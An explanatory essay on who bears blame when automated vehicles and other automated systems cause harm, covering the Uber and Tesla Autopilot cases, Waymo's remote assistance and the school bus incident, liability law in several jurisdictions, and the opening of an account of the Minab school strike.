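### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

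The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish developed the idea of a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), drawing on high-profile accidents involving automated systems. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone, Elish writes, protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* quotes this passage and applies the idea to Uber's operator.

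Aviation provides a model for assigning blame when automation fails. Software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight, but US rules and courts hold the pilots legally responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains. So pilots can be blamed when the software fails.

Two claims need testing here. One is that Vasquez had little control, and the other is that blaming her protected the system.

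The case does not fully fit Elish's idea, because Vasquez seems to have had more control than a driver who suddenly gets control back in heavy motorway traffic. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, which was her job. An attentive operator would have avoided the crash, but most operators would struggle to stay attentive. Both findings can be true, although Green argues that the NTSB contradicts itself by showing how badly people monitor automation and then naming the monitor as the probable cause. The first finding supports holding Vasquez accountable, and the second supports punishing her less and holding whoever designed the job more responsible.

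The second claim is more convincing. Volvo's simulation assumed that the driver did nothing, so if Uber had left the car's factory-installed automatic braking on, Herzberg would probably have survived even with Vasquez looking at a phone. Replacing Vasquez would have been a less reliable safeguard, because Uber had caught many other operators using their phones. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, although managers and engineers had more time than she did to make the car safer and their decisions affected every car in the fleet.

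The safety driver deserved some of the blame, so the case isn't a responsibility gap, but she was also a moral crumple zone because she took some blame that belonged to people at Uber. Herzberg's family received settlements without a public ruling on how much of the fault was Uber's. A jury would later have to decide that question about Tesla.

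## The Tesla Autopilot verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible. McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking at the road. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

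### What the car did and what the driver did

On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on, a few miles from home on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot combined cruise control that kept the car at a distance from the one ahead with Autosteer, which kept it in its lane. This made Autopilot a Level 2 system, so McGee was still the driver and had to watch the road.

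The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph while the software kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 150 feet away. It gave a visual alert, and no cause was recorded. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it.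 Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

By pressing the accelerator, McGee overrode the speed limit Tesla had set and stopped the cruise control from braking, but he didn't stop the steering. He never pressed the pedal past 20%, and Autopilot stayed engaged. The two sides disagreed about whether he had also disabled the separate emergency brake, which could work at up to 90 mph. In a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home, by contrast, the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which the NTSB found "overrode" Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports.

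### How the car monitored attention

The Model S monitored drivers' attention by checking for hands on the steering wheel. If it didn't detect them, it gave warnings, and after enough warnings it locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his last trip, he had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had records of this misuse but neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the system.

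For at least the last 20 seconds, however, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) cited this as evidence that the monitoring had not caused the crash. It arguably helps the plaintiffs more, because the monitor was meant to ensure that the driver watched the road, yet it registered nothing wrong while he was looking at the floor. Like the image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, it relied on something that usually accompanies what it was meant to detect. Four car models of the time used a camera facing the driver instead.

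### The plaintiffs' case

Benavides's estate and Angulo argued to the jury that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. Neither claim required proof that Tesla had been careless. Under Florida law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. It can also be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The defect must be a substantial cause of the injury, but it needn't be the only or main cause.

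The plaintiffs' first criticism was that Tesla let people use Autosteer on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual said it was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still turn it on in Key Largo. Cadillac already used geofencing to restrict its Super Cruise system to mapped roads. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

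Their second criticism was the weak monitoring. Alan Moore, one of their experts, said Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements and explained to drivers why it had disengaged. Their third criticism was that the car had detected the danger and done nothing. Moore thought an audible warning or braking at that moment would have avoided the crash or made it much less severe.

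The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing encouraged too much trust. Tesla said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that by the following year human intervention would make driving less safe. *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025) reports that other carmakers used more modest names for their systems, such as "driver assist".

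This argument only partly fits McGee. He said that Musk's statements hadn't affected his decision to buy the car, though he had probably watched online videos about it, including one of people driving without their hands. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. But the judge, Beth Bloom, held that a company's duty to warn depends partly on whether the danger is obvious to a reasonable person. Which statements McGee had heard didn't matter for that question.

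McGee knew that the car wasn't self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to brake for a parked car. "I trusted the technology too much," he testified. Bloom wrote that a reasonable juror could compare him to a captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes his copilot can step in. Anna, the night doctor in the invented hospital, made a similar mistake about her software.

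### Tesla's case

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had driven the road dozens of times and had always stopped at the junction by pressing the brake himself. He agreed that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. In Tesla's view, a carmaker that has repeatedly warned its customers is not automatically liable when drivers ignore the warnings.

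The company also argued that the car was as good as any on sale in 2019, which matters because Florida juries must consider what was technically possible when a product was made. More than 70 models had driver-assistance systems, and only the Cadillac used geofencing. Tesla considered it a poor comparison because Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Emergency brakes at the time were designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. Making them respond to objects outside the lane would have caused more braking for hazards that weren't there, and perhaps more rear-end collisions. Tesla said the car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and was not connected to the brakes.

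To support this, a Tesla expert ran tests with a 2019 Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Bloom excluded the daytime tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She allowed the night-time tests, in which the cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. Tesla told the court that no 2019 car could have avoided the collision.

That is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked, and Moore himself never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have worked. But it does little to answer the other two criticisms, which don't depend on whether a car can stop itself in the last few seconds. A geofence would have kept Autosteer off before McGee dropped his phone, and a camera might have detected him looking down even with his hands on the wheel.

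Tesla's better argument against those criticisms is that McGee might have crashed anyway. People dropped phones and reached for them long before Autopilot existed, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been just as distracted in an ordinary car. One of them, Mary Cummings, knew of no study showing that people reach for dropped objects more often when they use Autopilot.

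The plaintiffs only had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial cause, so they didn't have to rule this possibility out. It plausibly was a substantial cause. A driver steering for himself on a dark road has to look up again quickly to stay in his lane, whereas McGee's car stayed in its lane for him. Tesla called him reckless rather than complacent, but he could have been both, and his 23 strikeouts suggest that he habitually relied on the car.

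### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury first valued the harm without considering who had caused it. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, and the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports a combined $59 million for Benavides's parents. Compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for a loss, therefore totaled $129 million.

Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility among those who caused the harm and reduces what each owes accordingly. Tesla's 33% of $129 million came to $42.57 million, of which about $23.1 million was for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate. McGee's 67% came to $86.43 million, which Tesla didn't have to pay. He had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million. The plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle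 for $60 million.

Juries don't publish the reasons for their verdicts. A commentator in Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* infers that the jurors accepted the criticisms about unsuitable roads and weak monitoring. That is likely, but no formula converts those criticisms into a 33% share of fault rather than 20% or 45%, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million.

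The jury's division of blame also had a large effect because the victims were bystanders. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were drivers, and in most US states a driver who is mainly to blame recovers nothing. If McGee had been the only person injured and had sued in one of those states, Tesla would have owed nothing under the same division. In 2023, the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking.

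Punitive damages made up more than 80% of what Tesla was ordered to pay. The plaintiffs' lawyers had suggested at trial that Tesla hid or lost data from the crash, which an independent researcher later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and that the lawyers' argument had turned the jury against it. In October 2025, after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Such disputes matter beyond the size of the award because the manufacturer often holds the best evidence of what its software did.

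### The appeal

On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the trial evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July, several outside groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting the company. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

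In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups call the verdict an "innovation tax". They argue that Tesla might have limited its liability by selling a car with no driver assistance, and that leaving it out would lead to more deaths if such systems prevent accidents. The concern is reasonable, but a company can also reduce its risk by restricting the technology to suitable roads or checking where drivers are looking, as some competitors already did in 2019.

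The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the plaintiffs won on claims that require no fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. Federal courts normally follow such rulings when they apply state law. The plaintiffs can reply that McGee's record of strikeouts and the NTSB's recommendation gave Tesla notice of the danger, though it is debatable whether ignoring them comes close to manslaughter.

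Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied this cap to the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that otherwise a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount it owes in compensation.

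| Possible result of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Separately, a bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

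### Sharing responsibility in Florida and in Europe

The Florida jury could find that McGee should have been watching the road and also that Tesla had made it too easy for him not to, whereas Vasquez's conviction did not settle Uber's share of the blame. Under the jury's approach, a manufacturer is responsible for how its design affects the driver's behaviour as well as for faults in the machine. That makes it harder to use the driver as a moral crumple zone, although McGee had far more control over this crash than the term implies.

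The European Union divides liability for compensation differently. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a manufacturer owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's conduct combined with the defect to cause the injury. A court can reduce the amount only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible. The directive covers cars and medical software that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not cover a 2019 Model S. Had a European court found the same defect in a newer car, Tesla would have owed Angulo and Benavides's family their full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

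European victims therefore don't bear the risk that a careless driver can't pay. But the directive provides for compensation, not punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for pain and suffering than American juries do. A European case with the same facts would probably cost Tesla far less than $243 million.

The directive also addresses several points disputed in Miami. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble gives a lapse of concentration as an example of behaviour that a manufacturer should foresee. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by later software updates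 or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. They have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It is narrower than Tesla's argument that its car matched the rest of the industry, because a danger can be well known before most manufacturers address it.

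## Driverless taxis and the people who help them remotely

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee both sat in the driver's seat and were supposed to be watching the road, but a driverless taxi has nobody in that seat. It is a Level 4 system, which means it drives itself within a limited area. When its software is uncertain about something, it can send a question to a person hundreds of miles away. In January 2026 one of these people gave a wrong answer to a taxi in Austin, Texas, and the taxi drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

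### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, people at a distance answer queries from a driverless car or suggest what it should do, while the car still does the driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to the work of dispatchers who advise human truckers. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to reach a safe state on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway.

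Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week in American cities. Ryan McNamara, its head of global operations, described its system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request to a pool of workers, and an available worker with the right certification takes it. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The worker replies and returns to the pool, and the software decides whether to use the reply. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

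Remote assistance reverses the advisory design, with the human recommending and the agent deciding. The workers don't watch the cars between requests, so unlike Vasquez, they can't be blamed for failing to notice something that wasn't in a request.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers and controls the speed. Tesla allows this as a last resort. It told Markey in a letter that a remote operator can take control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its workers do have a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

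The difference matters partly because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and worker. A delay of a quarter of a second is a serious problem for someone steering around a cyclist but hardly affects someone deciding whether a road is closed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but reports finding no research or federal standard on how much delay remote assistance can tolerate.

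Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, but only American staff handle collisions and other complex events. This staffing provides 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly trips, even if nobody is ever idle. The cars evidently do most of their driving without help. But a reply takes only seconds, so workers could still answer several questions on every trip. All seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their workers step in.

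Some of this became public only through questioning at a Senate hearing. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, didn't mention the remote workers in the *Written Testimony* (2026) he submitted to the committee. When Senator Markey pressed him at the hearing, Peña said that the workers "provide guidance" and that the car is always in charge of the driving, The Blaze reported. He agreed that they help cars through difficult situations, but couldn't say how many worked overseas.

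### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and on an undivided road this applies in both directions. Waymo's cars had been breaking this rule since the start of the school year, at first because of a software fault. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path.

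Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the old software in December. In a letter to Waymo that NHTSA (2025) has published, the Austin school district said it had counted 19 violations, five of them after the company said on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update.

The events of 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7.55 a.m., in clear weather, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school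 bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the taxi and passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. By early March 2026, Austin's schools had reported thousands of such violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Waymo says that over 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. These figures don't excuse the taxi's violation, but they do mean that replacing the taxi with an ordinary driver wouldn't obviously have made those children safer.

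### Who could have kept the taxi waiting

The taxi had stopped, and it moved off after the worker told it that there was no reason to stay. The worker's answer decided whether the taxi passed the bus, so the worker had more influence than the word "advice" suggests, although Waymo can fairly say that the worker never drove the car.

Practical control takes information, time and skill as well as influence. Waymo trains its workers for each type of request and tests them before they answer live ones, so a lack of skill is not the obvious explanation. Time is harder to judge because the NTSB hasn't published how long the worker took or what the worker saw. Waymo measures its staff on speed as well as accuracy, which gives them a reason to hurry. But there was no need to hurry here, because the taxi was stationary and empty, and waiting for the bus to leave would have delayed it by perhaps a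 minute.

The worker had only the car's question and whatever images came with it, whereas a driver at the scene could have looked around, seen children at the kerb and waited to be sure. The question was also badly designed. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could mean that the worker saw a school bus with its lights off or didn't see a school bus at all. Separate questions might have exposed the mistake, because a car that had detected a school bus could have referred the question to someone else if the worker answered that it wasn't one. Four other vehicles had driven past before the worker answered, which may have made the bus look inactive.

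Waymo's main safeguard is that the car can reject bad advice. In an example from McNamara's letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself. It offers much less protection when the car requests help because it can't interpret what it sees, which is also when a wrong answer is most likely to go unchallenged. The software deferred to a person here much as the radiologists in the earlier experiments deferred to software.

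Markey's office makes a similar point about the taxi's failure to reject the answer, but it also asks whether the worker had an American driving licence and whether latency was to blame. These suspicions are weaker, because the worker was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second can't explain a wrong answer about a stationary bus unless the connection had failed in some other way.

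The people at Waymo's offices had the most time to make decisions. They chose which questions the software would send to remote workers and whether one worker's answer was enough to send the car past a bus. They could have required two workers to agree, as the EU's AI Act does for biometric identification, or programmed the car to stay stopped whenever its software was uncertain. By January they also knew that their cars had trouble with school buses. According to Peña's testimony, every Waymo software update goes through a review that ends with the company's Safety Board, which consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. The board had discussed the school buses on 2 December, when it decided on the recall.

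A remote worker who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and has to retrain before returning to live requests. That is a reasonable precaution, but Waymo's letter describes no other personal consequence. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause of the school bus incident, although School Bus Fleet's headline attributes it to human error. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The worker did make an error, but if the final report stops there, an anonymous employee in Michigan will have become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a decision about how cars should treat school buses.

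Remote workers have even less control in an emergency. Later in January, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked by itself. According to the NTSB, a remote worker, also in Novi, called emergency services after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Waymo doesn't expect its workers to prevent collisions, and nobody could do so within seconds from another state.

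On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had fixed the school bus problem, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA hasn't said how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker's answer. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

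### Texas, California and Germany

While an automated driving system is engaged, Texas law treats its owner as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic rules. Waymo owns the system, so Waymo broke the law on East Oltorf Street, and neither the worker nor a passenger would get the ticket.

At $300 each, tickets for all 19 violations that the school district counted in the autumn would have cost Waymo $5,700, which is not much of a deterrent to a company with 3,000 cars. The state's power over the whole fleet matters more. Since May 2026, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the department can restrict or suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. Before that, Texas let companies operate without a state permit, much as Arizona had let Uber test.

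California has long required a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to put driverless cars on the road and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. It also sets training requirements for remote workers. For years, its police had no good way to deal with a driverless car that broke a traffic rule, because an ordinary ticket needs a driver. Since July 2026, an officer has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is meant to give the department a record on which to restrict or withdraw the company's permit, and it doesn't impose a fine.

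A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" is available to each of them. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to judge it, and the supervisor decides whether to approve. The supervisor must also switch the driving system off when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. If an approved manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stop safely.

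On paper, that gives the supervisor better conditions than the worker in Novi had, because the law requires the vehicle to supply enough information to make a judgement. The law also gives the supervisor personal duties, and one who neglects them may be liable for negligence. The vehicle's registered keeper must compensate victims for injuries it causes, whether or not the supervisor or anyone else was at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. These rules remain in force in late 2026. Germany regulates remote driving separately and treats the person doing it as the driver.

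### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom has gone furthest in working out who should take on the driver's legal responsibilities. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides them between companies and, in some cars, a person on board.

An authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. It will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. To get a vehicle authorised, the company has to show that it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in, so a car that relied on someone like Vasquez could not qualify. The company remains responsible for keeping the vehicle up to that standard, including after software updates.

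Some authorised cars will still need a responsible person inside, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. According to the UK Parliament, that person is the driver while the self-driving feature is off and becomes the user-in-charge when it is on. As the user-in-charge, they have immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the company has to answer for it. The immunity doesn't cover matters a person can still control, such as insurance or the car's roadworthiness.

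The car can hand back control through a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set time to take over. If they don't take over in time, they lose their immunity, but the car must still be able to deal safely with getting no response. This addresses the problem of a driver suddenly getting control back in heavy motorway traffic, provided the period is long enough for someone who has legitimately been doing something else.

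Everyone in a driverless taxi is a passenger, and there is no user-in-charge. The taxi needs a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator would be mainly responsible for remote assistance, though the same company can also be the authorised self-driving entity.

Little of this applies yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but full implementation, including authorisation, is not expected until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The part on permits for automated passenger services, which allows taxi-like services to start under separate rules, has been in force since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving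 Regime* (2026) explains that companies will face restrictions on marketing driver assistance as self-driving from 7 January 2027. Such restrictions would have been relevant to the plaintiffs' complaints about how Tesla promoted Autopilot.

The government is still deciding how safe automated vehicles must be. In June 2026 its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed draft principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The Act requires these principles to aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, so a taxi that passed a stopped school bus would not meet it merely because five other drivers did the same.

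### One crash under the UK Act

Suppose the Act is fully in force and a driverless taxi approaches a school crossing in Leeds. A crossing attendant is holding up a stop sign, partly hidden by a parked van. The taxi stops and prompts a remote worker to say whether the attendant is still signalling. The worker says no. The taxi moves off and hits nine-year-old Hugo, who has stepped out from behind the van, breaking his leg.

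Hugo's family would claim from the taxi's insurer first. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate the victim of an accident caused by an automated vehicle while it was driving itself. The family needn't prove carelessness or a software defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, perhaps the software developer under product liability law. If Hugo had been partly at fault, a court could reduce his compensation, though it would expect little caution from a nine-year-old.

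Nobody would be prosecuted for careless driving, because there was no driver. The passengers had no control over the taxi. The worker gave information but didn't control the taxi's motion or monitor it in order to intervene, so a court probably wouldn't count them as the driver either. The worker's legal position would be different if they had been steering.

The regulator would look at both companies. The authorised self-driving entity would be responsible if its software should have recognised the stop sign, or should not have relied on one answer before moving off. The operator would be responsible if it had given the worker too many requests or too little training. The regulator could order changes, require the company to make amends, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation or licence. The Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*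 has a section on sanctions, but the government still has to write much of the detail into regulations.

Separate inspectors could investigate why the crash happened. Like the NTSB, they would try to prevent another one rather than establish blame. This division of labour is sensible because engineers are more likely to be frank with people who aren't trying to prosecute them.

Hugo's family would therefore receive money quickly and might see the taxi fleet taken off the road, but they might never meet anyone who accepted blame for the injury.

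### Whether a company can answer for a crash

Critics can reasonably object that this lets everyone off. A human driver who ignored the attendant could lose their licence or, in a worse case, go to prison, but a company can't be jailed and may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. At the same Senate hearing as Peña, the Tesla executive Lars Moravy said his company would accept responsibility for a software error "much in the same way that a driver takes liability", according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. That may be true for compensation, but Tesla's shareholders would pay it, and the company has no driving licence to lose.

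The immunity protects only people who had no real control over how the car drove. Convicting the person in the seat, as Arizona convicted Vasquez, gives people an individual to blame, but not necessarily the right one. Withdrawing a company's authorisation stops all its cars at once, so it can hurt the company far more than losing a licence hurts a driver. It is probably also a better way to prevent the next crash than convicting an individual.

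Individuals can still be prosecuted under the Act. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false information about safety or withholds what it should have disclosed, with heavier penalties if this is connected to a death or serious injury. It must nominate a person responsible for its information, and in some circumstances that person and any managers involved in the offence can be prosecuted too. Ordinary criminal law also applies, so a manager whose gross negligence caused a death could in principle be convicted of manslaughter.

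These offences deal mainly with dishonesty and extreme carelessness. They wouldn't cover executives who told the regulator everything but made a poor decision, such as letting a car drive across a school crossing based on one remote helper's answer. Most harm from driverless cars is likely to come from decisions like this, so the objection has some merit.

In Germany, the technical supervisor is a person who could answer for the outcome, but they see only a single manoeuvre and have to judge it from the data the vehicle sends. The people who approve the software have weeks to decide, full access to test results and the power to delay a release. A law could require them to explain a serious crash in public, even if they had committed no offence. At Waymo, it would apply to three executives, one of whom has already described the approval process to the Senate.

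## The missile strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had been a school for about ten years, but it was on a list of targets that analysts had compiled over decades. The American officers who planned the day's strikes were choosing fixed buildings from that list, so they could have waited, just as Waymo's taxi could have waited for the school bus and lost almost nothing.

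The evidence that the missiles were American is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The evidence about what went wrong is weaker and comes mostly from anonymous officials describing an investigation that the Pentagon had not published by mid-October.

### The strike and the death toll

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree"), stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The pupils were all civilians. Some were children of Guard officers and others came from local families, according to a reconstruction by AP (2026).

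The school was hit on a Saturday, when Iranian schools are open. American and Israeli strikes began across the country at 9.45 a.m., according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026), and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45. An injured teacher said it was hit at about 11.16, which fits better with one mother's memory of a call from the school at 11. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, quotes both women.

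Airwars counts at least two missiles and Just Security counts three. Fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to have used in this war, and a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the missiles were accurate, guided weapons that had not gone astray. They apparently hit the building that the strike's planners had chosen.

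Accounts differ on how much time there was to stop the attack after the first explosion. Just Security reports that the head teacher moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents before the second missile hit that room, which suggests a gap of a few minutes. But the injured teacher remembers less than a minute between the missiles, and an 11-year-old girl remembers a few seconds. If they are right, people had made every decision that mattered before the first missile arrived.

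The death toll has changed several times. The first two figures below come from AP's reconstruction and the other two from Airwars.

| Date | Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Iranian state media | About 150 |
| Soon afterwards | Iranian state media | 168 |
| 9 April 2026 | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 pupils and a six-month fetus |
| 8 October 2026 | Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children |

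Some news reports cite state media for a still higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The lower counts are more credible because Airwars identified all 157 people by name, and the prosecutor lowered the official toll after DNA tests even though the number 168 had become a national symbol. Iran's negotiators with the United States, for example, called their team "Minab 168".

### How the school stayed on the target list

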